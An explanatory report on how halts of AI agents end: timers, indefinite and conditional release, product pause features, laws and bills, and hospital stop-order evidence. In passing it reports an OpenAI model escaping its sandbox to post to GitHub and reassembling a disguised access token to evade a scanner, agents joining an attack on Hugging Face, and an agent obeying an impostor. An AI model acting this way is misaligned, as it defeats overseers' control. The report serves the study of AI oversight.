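# Should a halt on an AI agent expire on its own?

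## What is a halt on an AI agent, and in what ways can it end?

An AI agent is a language model plus a program that acts on what the model writes. The model alone produces only text. The program, which engineers call a harness, sends the model a task, reads the reply, runs any tool the reply specifies (a web search, a file edit, a payment), sends back the result and repeats the process. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, treats this loop of planning, acting and observing as the test of whether a system is an agent. Organisations already use agents to answer customers, process documents and write software.

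Sometimes an AI agent does something wrong and a person halts it. The halt can end on its own at a set time or last until a person lifts it. Which is better depends on what was halted, what kept running, and who is available when the halt is due to expire.

In a hypothetical case, a shop runs an agent that reads customers' complaints, checks them against the order records and pays refunds through a payment service. On a Friday evening, a worker notices that some customers have been refunded twice, and nobody knows why. The worker pauses the agent and goes home for the weekend, while refund requests keep arriving.

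*Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested the stop controls of six open-source frameworks for building agents. In one design, resuming a paused run made the program repeat steps it had finished before the pause, so a payment among those steps would go out twice.

### What counts as a halt

A halt is an outside action that stops an AI agent but does not delete it. A refusal comes from the model inside the agent and stops only one request. If the model in the refund agent declines to pay a suspicious claim, the agent still moves on to the next one. Throttling slows an agent without stopping it, as when the shop limits the agent to ten refunds an hour. Deletion leaves nothing to restart, so there is no question of how the stop should end.

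The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill that Congress has not enacted, also lists throttling, disabling a capability, suspending and shutting down as separate measures. A company under an emergency order would have to preserve the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the model, so the order would not destroy the model.

Engineers make the same distinction between pausing an agent and ending it. The design proposal *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) has one state for suspended agents and another for terminated ones. Terminating an agent requires canceling its outstanding tool calls, revoking its access tokens, and closing its sessions. Suspension can leave all of these in place.

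### Where a halt takes hold, and what it misses

A halt doesn't need the model's cooperation, because the model only writes requests and other software carries them out. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study, gives the example of email. The model can write a request to send a message, but the program with the email account sends it. If someone revokes that program's password, no message leaves the account, whatever the model writes.

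Perez counts at least six sites where someone can halt an agent. Different firms often control these sites, and a halt at any one of them is partial.

| Site | What a halt there stops | What keeps going | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's output | New instructions from the model | The program may carry out instructions it already has | Model provider |
| The tool connections | The program's access to a tool or service | The program may retry, pick another tool or find another route | The business that deploys the agent |
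| The program's server | The program on that server | The model stays available to other callers, and someone can start the program elsewhere | That business or its cloud operator |
| The model's servers | The model's answers to requests | The program keeps running, with tool calls already on their way | Model provider |
| The chips | Access to processors | Export controls govern who acquires chips, so chips already in place run on | Chip maker or regulator |
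| The power supply | Equipment that loses electricity | Effects elsewhere remain, and the cut may corrupt the logs | Utility or data centre |

The shop can probably reach two of the six: the tool connections and, perhaps through its cloud operator, the program's server. If the pause button cuts the agent off from the payment service, the program may keep running and try again. If the button shuts down the server, refunds that the payment service has already accepted can still go through. No halt can recover money that has already reached a customer's account.

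Another way to halt an agent is to cut power to the machine it runs on. In *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Hall quotes Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, on how simple this is locally: "You literally unplug a cable." Vermeer thinks that doing this on a global scale would be almost impossible. Even locally, someone has to know which cable to unplug, and unplugging it doesn't stop work that has moved to another company's machines.

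Perez acknowledges that the list of six places to stop an agent is incomplete. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents under test exchanged messages through a shared repository of software components, although the company had meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 700 of them joined an attack on the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The channel between the agents was another place to stop them.

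Khan's tests give the firmest evidence of how much gets past a halt in practice. In five of the six frameworks, a run waiting for a person's approval held back one branch of its work while a parallel action went ahead. When Khan connected live models to unmodified frameworks, this happened in 215 of 1,200 runs. That rate shouldn't be taken as typical, because in more natural customer-service tasks the models made their changes one at a time, so no parallel change could go ahead. Khan also found actions that took effect after the person had seen the run cancelled, or after the program had reported a timeout.

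Work can continue after a halt, either by design or because of an error. The Model Context Protocol is a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Under it, the receiver of a cancellation "is not obligated to actually stop the work", according to *Airlock* (2026), a study of how to contain misbehaving agents. Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, describes a command that ran to completion even though the screen showed it as aborted. Joshi's own harness failed the checklist item on making a stop true everywhere.

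*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a case that fits the shop well. An operator cancels a task and gets a confirmation, revokes the access token, and sees the local program exit. All three suggest that the task has stopped. But before any of this, another company's queue accepted a message from the task, and a worker process there can still act on it. In Zhu and Wang's small set of tests, cancellation alone did not stop an action that was already scheduled. When they also added a block at the service that would carry out the action, the service rejected it.

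The people who press the button often can't tell which of these situations they are in. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (Yan, 2026) reconstructed 30 incidents with coding agents from public bug reports and found that a stop often prevented the next step but left a state that the user couldn't trust. Yan chose the incidents for their detail, so they don't show how common this problem is. They are still relevant to timers, because a timer starts when someone presses the button, and the work may not have stopped by then.

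### What ends a halt

The release is the act or event that ends a halt and lets the agent run again. Release designs differ most in what happens when nobody acts, as is the case at the shop from Friday evening until Monday morning.

Suppose the worker sets the pause for 24 hours. This is a timed halt, and unless someone renews it, it ends on Saturday evening and the agent goes back to paying refunds, whether or not the fault is still there. That works well if the cause was temporary, such as a brief outage at the payment service. If the cause was a bug, the double payments resume that night with nobody in the shop. Perez argues that emergency orders against agents should expire this way unless the authority shows again that they are necessary.

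An indefinite halt lasts until someone with authority lifts it. The shop may eventually have no reason for the halt except that nobody has looked at it again, which makes it a forgotten halt. A review date partly remedies this by requiring someone to look at the halt by a set time. The agent stays stopped in the meantime, and it remains stopped if that person misses the date.

If only someone with authority can lift a halt, there must also be a reliable way to check who that person is. Perez recounts a case in which a stranger changed his display name to match that of an agent's owner and gave the agent instructions. The agent shut itself down, deleted its files and transferred its administrative privileges to him. An impostor may be able to lift a halt in the same way.

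Under conditional release, a halt ends only when there is evidence that its cause is gone, whatever the date. The shop might require someone to find the bug, replay Friday's refunds on a test copy and confirm that each customer is paid once. If nobody does that work, the agent stays off, as it would under an indefinite halt. Unlike an indefinite halt, conditional release doesn't let the manager restart the agent on a hunch.

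A prominent halt from June 2026 ended on the basis of evidence, though it applied to whole models rather than a single agent. The US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, citing a demonstrated way around their safeguards. According to Perez, access returned in stages after Anthropic trained a classifier, a filter that screens requests, to block that method.

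A single design can also use both evidence and a timer. The pause in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) ends when a stated condition becomes true or when an optional timeout runs out. The timeout can end the pause even if the condition never becomes true, but a pause without a timeout can last forever.

A halt can also end with a trial restart, a limited return to operation that stops if the fault recurs. On Monday the shop could let the agent pay ten small refunds while a separate program compares the payments and reinstates the halt at the first duplicate. The agent stays stopped until someone starts the trial, though the shop could have a timer start it instead. If a timer starts it and nothing checks for duplicates, the trial differs from a timed halt only in that the shop's initial losses would be smaller.

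A time limit can also apply to the agent's permission to run instead of to the halt. Under a lease, that permission lapses at a set time unless someone renews it; with a heartbeat, the agent stops when a regular signal fails to arrive. Either way, the agent stops by default. Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, described to Hall a data-centre chip that uses a heartbeat: "Every minute, some message must come in", or the system does not operate. If the refund agent had a lease that ran out at closing time each Friday, it would be off all weekend, whether or not it had a fault. Such limits can still fail if the code that enforces them is faulty. In one of Yan's incidents, a schedule that a user had capped at 17 runs kept running past the cap.

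### When the order ends and the agent doesn't start, or the reverse

The end of a stop order and the restart of the agent are separate events, as the Anthropic case shows. The government's order covered foreign nationals, but Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. This made the halt much wider than the order. The government could lift its order, but Anthropic had to put the models back into service, and it finished the worldwide return of Fable 5 on July 1.

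At the shop, the 24-hour pause may run out on Saturday evening while the server is off, so the order to stop has ended but the agent still isn't running. The agent may also restart while the pause is in force, if a colleague who hasn't heard about the pause starts the program on a second server that has no record of it. The agent then pays refunds again although nobody has released it.

A restart has its own dangers, whatever triggers it. If the double payments came from the repeat-on-resume fault that Khan found, the agent could pay some customers yet again when someone presses "resume". Yan describes a resumed task that displayed an older history as the current one. Before the refund agent restarts, someone would want to know which refunds it will treat as unpaid.

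### Too early or too late

Any rule for ending a halt can go wrong in two ways. The agent may restart too early, so that the fault causes damage again, or it may stay stopped after the reason for the halt has gone. A timed halt makes an early restart more likely, because the agent restarts if nobody acts, while an indefinite halt makes it more likely that the agent stays stopped too long.

The harm from each error depends on the agent's job. If the shop's refund agent restarts too early, the shop has more money to recover, some of which it may never get back. If it restarts too late, customers wait and staff pay refunds by hand. The paused refund agent is close to a safe state, one in which being stopped does no further harm. Other agents have no safe state. Perez imagines one that allocates a country's energy and diverts so much power to its own computation that the desalination plants stop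 working. Halting that agent doesn't restore the water, and the plants need days to recover.

The shop worker has an easier problem, but must still choose on Friday evening, before anyone knows whether the cause was a bug or a temporary outage.

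## How do halts on AI agents end today, in products and in law?

Someone else may have already made that choice for the shop worker. Software for running agents comes with its own rule for what happens after a stop, and the person who presses the button may never have read it.

### What products do when nobody answers

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* presents a design for software that checks an agent's actions before they take effect. Its Pause operation saves the agent's state so that the agent can resume from the same point. A pause can end when a condition is met or when a timeout expires. In the paper's example, an agent attempts a high-impact tool call but its authority to make the call is in doubt, so Pause holds the call while a second check of that authority runs.

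Suppose the pause has a one-minute timeout and the check hangs. After a minute the agent resumes, although nobody has established that it had the authority to act. If the check had finished, Pause would have passed proof of the result to the later checks, but after a timeout there is none. The later checks may still block the call, so a timeout isn't the same as approval, but whoever sets the timeout is relying on them. This fits poorly with the rest of the design, in which an action goes ahead only if every layer of enforcement confirms that it has done its part.

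The design also includes an Escalate operation, which sends the decision to a person or to an agent with more authority. The original agent stays stopped until an answer comes. Another operation, Defer, has a condition and a deadline, but when the deadline passes, the software examines the case again and often replaces the deferral with a pause or an escalation. The deadline is similar to a review date, except that software does the review.

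A developer who wants the refund agent to hold a suspicious payment could use Escalate or Pause. If a manager misses the request on Saturday, the customer is still unpaid on Monday with Escalate, but may have been paid twice with Pause and a one-hour timeout. A worker who sees "paused" on the screen on Friday evening can't tell which one the developer used.

A pause with no timeout can last indefinitely. According to the paper, an endless pause at the moment an action would take effect looks the same from outside as a refusal. An approval request that nobody answers also amounts to a refusal in practice, even if nobody meant to refuse. Tests of the design so far cover only the decision-making part of the software, not a complete system with a live agent, so they can't show how often a timeout would let something harmful through.

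OpenAI lets the user decide whether to end a halt. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the company's safeguards for a model that can work alone for hours or days. A monitor reviews the whole run, because steps that look harmless one at a time can add up to something nobody would have approved. In one run, after a scanner blocked the model from using an access token, the model split the token into two fragments, disguised them and put them back together when it needed them. If the monitor detects signs that the model is getting round a limit, it can pause the session and alert the user. The user then examines what happened and can let the model continue if the alarm was false.

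OpenAI doesn't mention a timer that would restart the session without the user, or say what happens if the user never responds, though presumably the session stays paused. The obvious weakness is that the user who can release the model also wanted the task done, and may have been waiting a day for it. OpenAI made the first version of these safeguards deliberately cautious and has been reducing unnecessary interruptions since. That is sensible, because a user who has dismissed many false alarms may well dismiss the next alert without reading it.

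The business software company ServiceNow offers a kill switch with a different purpose, described in *Kill Switch in Now Assist AI Agents* (2026). Its customers set up triggers, which are rules that start an agent when a record matches some description. A badly written trigger can start the agent on the same record repeatedly, and the customer pays each time. The kill switch counts the starts once a day. By default, a trigger counts as a runaway if it fires five times on each of 25 records within 24 hours. The people who created the trigger and the agent get a warning email after the first such day and a stronger one after the second. On the third day in a row, the software disables the trigger if the customer has turned on "enforce mode". The default mode only sends the emails.

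If the owner ignores the emails, the agent keeps running in the default mode. In enforce mode, it stops on the third day, after the trigger has fired at least 375 times at the default thresholds. The trigger then stays off until someone turns it back on. ServiceNow describes no automatic re-enabling and doesn't specify which staff may re-enable a trigger, although each email links directly to the settings.

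Turning the trigger back on resets the count to the first day. If nobody has corrected the rule, the agent can run unchecked for another three days before the kill switch disables it again. That delay may be tolerable when the damage is a larger software bill, the problem ServiceNow built the switch to solve, but it would be much too long if the agent were issuing double refunds.

### How three halts ended in 2026

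OpenAI built its monitor during a halt it had imposed on one of its own models. Some of its staff had limited access to the new model, which had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry, when it began to do things that earlier tests hadn't caught. In one evaluation, the model was told to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat, but the benchmark came with instructions to post them on the public site GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a hole in the sandbox, the closed environment meant to keep it off outside systems, and then posted the results on GitHub. OpenAI paused internal access.

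OpenAI has not indicated that it set a date for the model's return. It changed the model's training, added the monitor and then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity. It restored limited access under monitoring and, several weeks later, reported no serious circumvention.

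This was a conditional release with a soft condition. OpenAI chose, ran and graded the test itself. The company acknowledges that the model may not try the same thing again in a replay, so a replay without misbehavior may mean that the safeguards worked or that the model happened to behave. One of the misses OpenAI graded as low in severity was a command to kill every process the model had permission to kill. The command timed out before it ran. Bringing the model back for a few users under monitoring was probably more useful than the replay, since a recurrence would have shown up in real use and OpenAI could have paused access again.

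OpenAI's next halt lasted two weeks, but it was not set to expire after a fixed time. The company stopped reinforcement learning on new models after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, according to The Stack's *OpenAI took a two-week break from training new models to improve safety*. Reinforcement learning is training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the scores it gets. During the break, OpenAI strengthened its research environments, attacked them to look for weaknesses and extended its monitoring.

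OpenAI said afterwards that the pause had lasted two weeks, but that doesn't mean it fixed the length at the start. It also didn't restart everything when the two weeks were over. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold while the company did smaller runs as a trial for it, checked its safeguards and gathered more evidence about how the models behaved. The Stack reports no date for the end of that hold.

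The third halt was Anthropic's withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 under a directive the US Commerce Department issued on June 12. The directive covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees. Perez cites an Axios report that Anthropic had 90 minutes to take Fable 5 down. The government loosened its restrictions on Mythos by June 26, access returned on June 30, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again on July 1.

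Anthropic objected that the way around its safeguards was narrow and already known, that other public models could do similar things, and that nobody had shown any harm. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The government has never published the directive, so outsiders can't check whether it contained an end date or a condition for release.

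This looks like conditional release, since the government validated Anthropic's new filter before access was restored. But evidence that the filter worked may not have been the only condition. The law firm Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026) describes the return as a negotiation that ended in commitments on both sides, and Perez mentions a commitment to protocols for future releases. The quality of those protocols has no bearing on whether the filter worked. When no law specifies what it takes to end a halt, the party that imposed it can ask for more than evidence of a fix.

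A fourth case shows how a halt can include the condition for lifting it from the start. In August 2026, OpenAI couldn't rule out that Astra, a model then in development, had reached its highest level of hacking ability. It paused only the internal activities that didn't meet stricter security controls, and Perez notes that development continued. Staff who wanted to resume a paused activity would have known what requirements it had to meet. Outsiders often know much less. Anthropic, for example, didn't disclose until August that it had frozen some of its training environments in April.

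### What enacted law provides

Perez surveyed forty AI laws, standards and company policies for requirements on stopping a system. Seven contain a binding requirement: the EU AI Act, a California law on labelling AI content, two sets of Chinese rules, two Korean acts and Vietnam's AI law. Of these, only the EU act, the older Korean act and the Vietnamese law provide a way to stop a system while it is running. The other four provide for measures such as suspending a service or withdrawing a customer's licence. None of the forty settles who may authorise a return to service, or on what evidence.

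Perez doesn't claim the list is complete. It includes enacted laws that aren't yet in force but leaves out laws on older activities that now involve AI, such as vehicle codes. The rules for returning a self-driving car to the road could be more detailed, and this count wouldn't include them.

The laws, and two bills that Congress and California's legislature have not passed, contain many time limits, but none of those in the table ends a halt.

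| Law or bill | Time limit | What the limit governs |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | At most 15 working days | How long a company has to fix, withdraw or recall a system that presents a risk |
| California AI Transparency Act | 96 hours | How soon a provider must revoke the licence of a customer who has removed the system's ability to label its output |
| China's 2023 rules on generative AI | A period the regulator sets | How long a provider has to make corrections before the regulator may suspend the service |
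| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | 48 hours | How soon a company must ask the government to reconsider an order |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Five days | How long the government has to answer |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | 60 days | How soon the company must go to court |
| PAUSE Act (bill) | 72 hours | How close together two signs of crisis must come before a chatbot has to go silent |

Under the EU AI Act, a company that supplies a high-risk AI system must give it a stop button or something equivalent. The business using the system assigns someone to oversee it, and that person can press the button, but no public authority can. A business that has reason to think its use of the system presents a risk must suspend that use and notify the supplier and the authorities. The Act doesn't specify when use may resume. Presumably the business decides, since it imposed the suspension. Perez points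 out that such a business may lack the information to judge whether it needed to stop, so it is not well placed to judge whether the danger has passed.

National authorities in the EU have a slower power over whether a system stays on the market. They first give the company time to fix the problem. If it fails to act, they must take "provisional measures" to restrict, withdraw or recall the system. If the measure is found to be justified, every member state must restrict the system too. This procedure tests whether the authority was right to act, not whether the company has since fixed the system.

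Korea's older act allows the head of any central government agency to request an emergency shutdown "to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies". The developer, provider or user who receives the request must comply unless there is good cause not to. A company could argue that the shutdown lapses once the harm is no longer imminent. But it's unclear who would declare the danger over, because so many agencies can make the request and no dedicated body supports any of them.

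The newer Korean act, in force since January 2026, comes closer to a release rule. The Minister of Science and ICT may order a company to cease or correct a breach of its safety duties. Perez reads this as allowing the minister to keep a high-impact system out of service until the required safeguards are in place, in which case completing the repair would end the halt. The minister can give the order only after an investigation, so it isn't much use when a system must be stopped immediately.

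Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, divides responsibility for stopping a system more completely than any other national law in the survey. After a serious incident, the developer and the provider must fix the system, suspend it temporarily or recall it, and a state agency can also require a temporary suspension. The law sets no length for a temporary suspension. The agency can also require a reassessment of the system, but in the English translation that Perez reproduces, reassessment is an alternative to suspension, not a condition for lifting one.

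Company policies have clearer rules for halting development than for halting agents already at work. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, commits the company to halt development of a model that reaches its "Critical" threshold until it has specified safeguards that meet a matching standard. The halt therefore ends on a condition, though a lenient one, because specifying a safeguard is easier than showing that it works. According to Perez, the framework covers only halts on development.

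### The AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. House of Representatives bill would give the Secretary of Homeland Security an emergency power to stop an AI system. The Secretary must first determine that a covered incident has happened, such as a system concealing its actions from a monitor, or unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage. The Secretary may then order the company to take action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, up to a complete shutdown.

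The refund shop is far too small for the bill, which covers only companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a system that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop. The refund agent's model provider could easily qualify. An order against that provider might stop the shop's agent along with thousands of others, and the shop would learn of the order from the provider's notice.

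A company that receives the order must carry it out, preserve evidence and confirm to the Secretary that it has complied. The Secretary must then verify compliance through an audit, an inspection or some other forensic review, and report to Congress on the incident and the action ordered. The bill has no procedure for checking whether the company has repaired the fault. It also sets no length for the order, no review date and no condition for release, so the halt would be indefinite.

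The company can petition for reconsideration, but the order stays in force in the meantime. If the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the petition counts as refused, so any failure to act prolongs the halt. The rule does have one advantage for the company, which will have an answer, even if only a refusal by default, within seven days of the order.

The 48-hour deadline for asking is the more serious problem. Two days may be enough to argue that the Secretary made a mistake, but it is hardly enough to find and fix a fault in a frontier model. In the June case, the fix and the model's return took 18 days. Under the bill, a company in the same position would have had a fix to show more than two weeks after the deadline. It could still go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order, but only to have the order reviewed, not to get a ruling on the repair.

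The Secretary could presumably withdraw an order at any time. A company could write to ask for this, and might argue that the order is no longer proportionate once the danger has gone. But the bill wouldn't require anyone to reply. Defying an order could bring penalties of up to $20 million a day, so a company that isn't sure whether the order still applies will probably keep its system off.

Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the bill on July 23, 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported in late November that it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee and mentioned no amendment. Lieu, whom House Democrats have just elected to their fourth-highest post, wants Congress to pass it before the session ends. Congress would have time to add a release rule, and a short amendment could create a duty to consider new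 evidence whenever the company submits it. Broadband Breakfast also points out a gap in the bill's coverage, which excludes incidents during structured testing even though the attack on Hugging Face that preceded the bill began inside an OpenAI test.

### A chatbot that waits for a person

California has enacted two AI safety laws, neither of which requires a kill switch, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. A third California bill, the PAUSE Act, didn't pass. It concerned companion chatbots, which hold conversations rather than carry out tasks as agents do, but it had a plainer rule for ending a halt than any of the laws in force.

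Under the PAUSE Act, if a user twice gave credible signs of being in crisis within 72 hours, the operator would have had to stop the chatbot from replying until a human moderator had reviewed what the user wrote, in context, and decided what to do. The operator could not have described the silence to the user as a punishment. As Perez notes, the moderator would have been an employee or agent of the operator, so the decision would have stayed inside the company.

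The halt depended on a moderator's judgment, and no timer would restart the chatbot if the moderator was slow. That is defensible, because the chatbot might be making things worse. But silence isn't necessarily safe either, since the user may be alone and in distress at three in the morning, and Perez mentions no deadline for the moderator. A sensible time limit here would apply to the moderator's review, while the chatbot stays silent and the screen shows a crisis line.

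### Perez and Hadfield on how an order should end

Perez proposes a different emergency order, directed at the companies that supply an agent's computing power, host its model or carry its requests to other services. An agency could issue such an order only when necessary to prevent serious and imminent harm. The order would expire after a short period fixed by law, as some emergency court orders do, unless the agency showed again that it was necessary. It would have to state the reasons for it, the conditions for resuming and who may certify that the company has met them.

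The case for an expiry date is that an order could disrupt many of a hosting company's customers, most of whom have nothing to do with the dangerous agent, and that in an emergency the agency would act before it had all the facts. Perez wants each order to identify the activity it stops and to limit disruption to everyone else. An expiry date limits how long that disruption lasts, because the order ends unless the agency justifies extending it. By contrast, an order under the AI Kill Switch Act would stand if the Secretary did nothing.

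Perez's order has both an expiry date and conditions for resuming, and it can expire before those conditions are met. If an order lasts ten days and the company hasn't fixed the fault by the tenth, the agency should have no trouble renewing it, since an unrepaired fault is good evidence that the halt is still necessary. But if the responsible official is ill and nobody files the renewal, the order lapses even though the fault remains.

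That lapse would often do less harm than a timeout in the Pause operation, because the end of an order doesn't itself restart the agent. A company that knows about a fault and might be sued may well leave the agent off. There is less protection if the order was against a company that only carries the agent's requests. The agent's program could have kept running and retrying, and its requests would get through as soon as the connection reopened.

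Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, proposes using a public register to stop models and agents. Developers would have to register their most advanced models with the government, and agents would also need to be registered. Commercial buyers would have to check that a model's registration was valid, possibly each time they called it, and anyone dealing with an agent would check its registration too. If the government suspended a model's registration, businesses could no longer lawfully buy its services. An agent could lose its registration if it broke the law or its training didn't meet the required standard.

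Hadfield wants the register mainly because governments can't regulate models they know nothing about and courts need to know whom to hold responsible for an agent's acts. The off-switch is meant to work fast and to give owners a reason to train their agents properly and keep them within the law, since an agent without a registration quickly loses its economic value. Perez cites this proposal as one in which a suspension has no time limit. Hadfield sets no length for a suspension but doesn't argue that it should be unlimited.

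Requiring proof that an agent now complies is a better way to end the loss of its registration than setting a date. If the registration came back automatically after thirty days, the owner could wait out the month and change nothing.

The argument doesn't carry over to the suspension of a model. In Hadfield's example, a developer discloses a dangerous capability that other developers haven't yet tested for, and the government can then suspend a model while the risk is unclear. The model's developer may have done nothing wrong, and everyone is waiting for test results. A suspension with no end date could outlast the tests just because no official reviewed it. Perez's requirement of a fresh showing would help prevent that. If an automatic return seems too risky for a model that might have the capability, a review date would require an official to look at the results while the model stayed off.

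## What happens to stops and other interventions that people forget?

When an official never reviews a suspension, it continues because someone has to act to end it and nothing prompts them to, not because the official decided to keep it. Most forgotten halts probably come about the same way. The person who set the halt goes off shift or changes jobs, nobody has written down the reason, and no date or message reminds anyone to review it.

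Suppose the worker who paused the shop's refund agent on Friday is ill on Monday. The manager sees "paused" on the screen and assumes someone is looking into it. Staff pay refunds by hand, and within two weeks this has become the shop's normal practice. Nobody knows whether restarting the agent would be safe, because the worker never recorded which customers got two payments.

Hospitals have measured this kind of forgetting, because their staff start many treatments that someone else has to remember to end.

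### Catheters that nobody remembers

A urinary catheter is a tube that drains the bladder, and each extra day with one raises the patient's risk of infection. AHRQ's *Reducing Unnecessary Urinary Catheter Use* (2013), a review for the US government's health-research agency, lists the four steps that most hospitals need to remove one. A doctor notices the catheter, realises that the patient no longer needs it and writes an order, and then a nurse removes it. If the doctor never notices the catheter, it stays in. An indefinite halt on an AI agent likewise stays in place unless someone notices it and acts to lift it.

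Sanjay Saint, a doctor who studied the problem, told PSNet, the same agency's patient-safety site, how the research began. When he asked residents about removing a patient's catheter, they often asked whether the patient had one. Saint wasn't sure either, so they all went to the bed and lifted the sheet.

In *Are physicians aware of which of their patients have indwelling urinary catheters?*, Saint and colleagues (2000) asked 256 doctors and medical students at four US hospitals whether each patient in their care had a catheter the previous afternoon. The researchers checked the answers by examining the patients. Of 469 patients, 117 had a catheter. Several people looked after each of these 117, which gave 319 answers, and in 88 (28%) the doctor or student didn't know about the catheter.

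About a third of the catheters had no good medical reason. Doctors and students were unaware of those 41% of the time, compared with 21% for the justified ones. This may be because a doctor who is using a catheter to measure urine output has a reason to think about it, or because a catheter is left in too long when the doctor doesn't know it's there. A single survey can't determine which. Unneeded halts are probably also easier to overlook than needed ones, since a halt that still protects something tends to come up in conversation.

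Senior doctors, who had the most authority to order a removal, were unaware 38% of the time, the highest rate of any group. Students were unaware 21% of the time, though Saint and colleagues couldn't rule out chance as the reason for the difference.

Forgetting also seems to depend on who is in charge. *Risks of forgotten double-J ureteric stents after ureterorenoscopic lithotripsy in Taiwan* covers 13,058 patients who received a temporary tube in the urinary tract after a procedure to break up stones. Six months later, 89 of them still had it. Doctors who weren't urologists had treated 65% of those 89 patients but only 11% of the others. The study doesn't establish why, but a doctor who seldom places these tubes may have no routine for calling patients back. Similarly, a shop worker who has paused an agent once in two years may have no routine for checking on the pause.

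### Reminders, and orders that expire

Hospitals have tried two remedies for forgotten catheters. One is a reminder, such as a checklist item, a sticker on the chart or a message on a screen. If everyone ignores it, the catheter stays in. The other is a stop order, which makes the order for the catheter expire, often after 24 to 48 hours, unless a doctor or nurse acts to keep it. In the comparison with AI agents, the catheter corresponds to the halt, and the stop order, despite its name, corresponds to the timer that ends the halt.

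*Systematic review and meta-analysis* (Meddings and colleagues, 2010) pooled 14 studies, nine of reminders and five of stop orders. With a reminder or stop order, the rate of catheter infections fell by 52%, and patients had a catheter for 2.61 fewer days on average, a drop of 37%. *Strategies to prevent catheter-associated urinary tract infections in acute-care hospitals*, the 2022 update of guidance for US hospitals, cites a review in which infections fell by 53%.

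The studies pooled by Meddings and colleagues give good evidence that prompting people helps, but they don't show whether an expiry date helps more than a reminder. Only the stop-order studies showed a statistically significant cut in the time patients had a catheter. The estimated cut was larger for reminders, at 1.54 standardised units compared with 0.30 for stop orders. These units divide the difference between two groups by how much patients vary. But the reminder estimate was so imprecise that chance could account for it (p = 0.071, just short of the usual threshold).

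There is much less evidence on the opposite error, removing a catheter too early. The patient then needs another one, which is painful and carries risks. Only four of the 14 studies reported how often that happened, and it was rare with or without the remedy. AHRQ found 12 later studies, none of which reported on harm from early removal.

Even after a catheter order expires, a nurse has to take the tube out at the bedside, and may see there that the patient still needs it. A catheter stop order is therefore more like a review date with a push towards removal than a software timer.

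Staff on 36 of 37 German hospital wards said they reassessed each catheter daily, but only a third of the wards documented it, according to *Implementation of the updated 2015 Commission for Hospital Hygiene and Infection Prevention*. Meddings (2013) argued in an editorial that a reminder's success depends heavily on how doctors and nurses already behave and talk to one another. Similarly, a review date won't do much if nobody at the shop opens the calendar.

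### Drug orders that ended too soon

Drug orders are a closer match for a software timer, because the doses stop when the order expires. In US hospitals, a drug order with no stated length must end automatically after a reasonable time set by the medical staff. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, enforces this federal rule. Automatic expiry prevents needless treatment, but it can also cut off treatment for a patient who is still ill.

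In 1991, Cleary and Nolan reported that antibiotic treatment had failed six times in one year at their own hospital, in five patients, because nobody renewed an order that had reached its stop date. The patients missed two to seven days of treatment. Four of them may have stayed in hospital longer as a result, and the missed doses possibly contributed to one death. In five of the six failures, staff hadn't attached the expiry notice to the doctor's orders.

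*Effect on Duration of Antimicrobial Therapy* (Engels, Evans and McKenna, 2004) describes a 452-bed teaching hospital that twice changed its rule on when drug orders expire. Orders used to lapse after seven days. In July 2000, the hospital abolished the rule because junior doctors weren't renewing orders in time and patients were missing doses. Antibiotic courses then grew longer, so in December 2001 it made antibiotic orders expire again, this time after five days. The researchers audited about 5,000 courses under each arrangement.

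| Expiry rule | Up to 8 days | 9 to 20 days | More than 20 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 7 days | 88.2% | 10.9% | 0.9% |
| None | 82.8% | 15.0% | 2.2% |
| After 5 days | 84.4% | 14.2% | 1.4% |

Courses under the five-day limit were nearly as long as those with no limit, though they should have been the shortest. Engels and colleagues suspect that five days was too early for doctors to decide, so the doctors ordered longer courses to stop the reminders. A shortage of pharmacists may have contributed. The researchers didn't read the patients' records, so they couldn't tell which of the long courses were mistakes. The hospital dropped the five-day limit as well.

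If a team sets a 24-hour timer on every halt but 24 hours is never enough to find a bug, staff will learn to renew the halt without thinking or to set the longest period the software offers. Public Health Ontario warns of the same automatic renewal with antibiotics, when a doctor who doesn't know the patient reorders the drug without reassessing the need for it.

Some hospitals have made expiry safer by having a pharmacist check expired orders. Dutcher, Yeager and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing an intervention to improve the safety of automatic stop orders*, studied three Philadelphia hospitals where antibiotic orders expired after seven days. From November 2015, each order appeared on a pharmacist's screen as soon as it expired. If the patient's notes suggested that the doctor had meant to continue the drug, the pharmacist contacted the doctor. Over 13 months, pharmacists contacted doctors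 401 times, and doctors reordered the drug in 295 of those cases, including 52 of the 59 that involved the most dangerous infections, such as sepsis.

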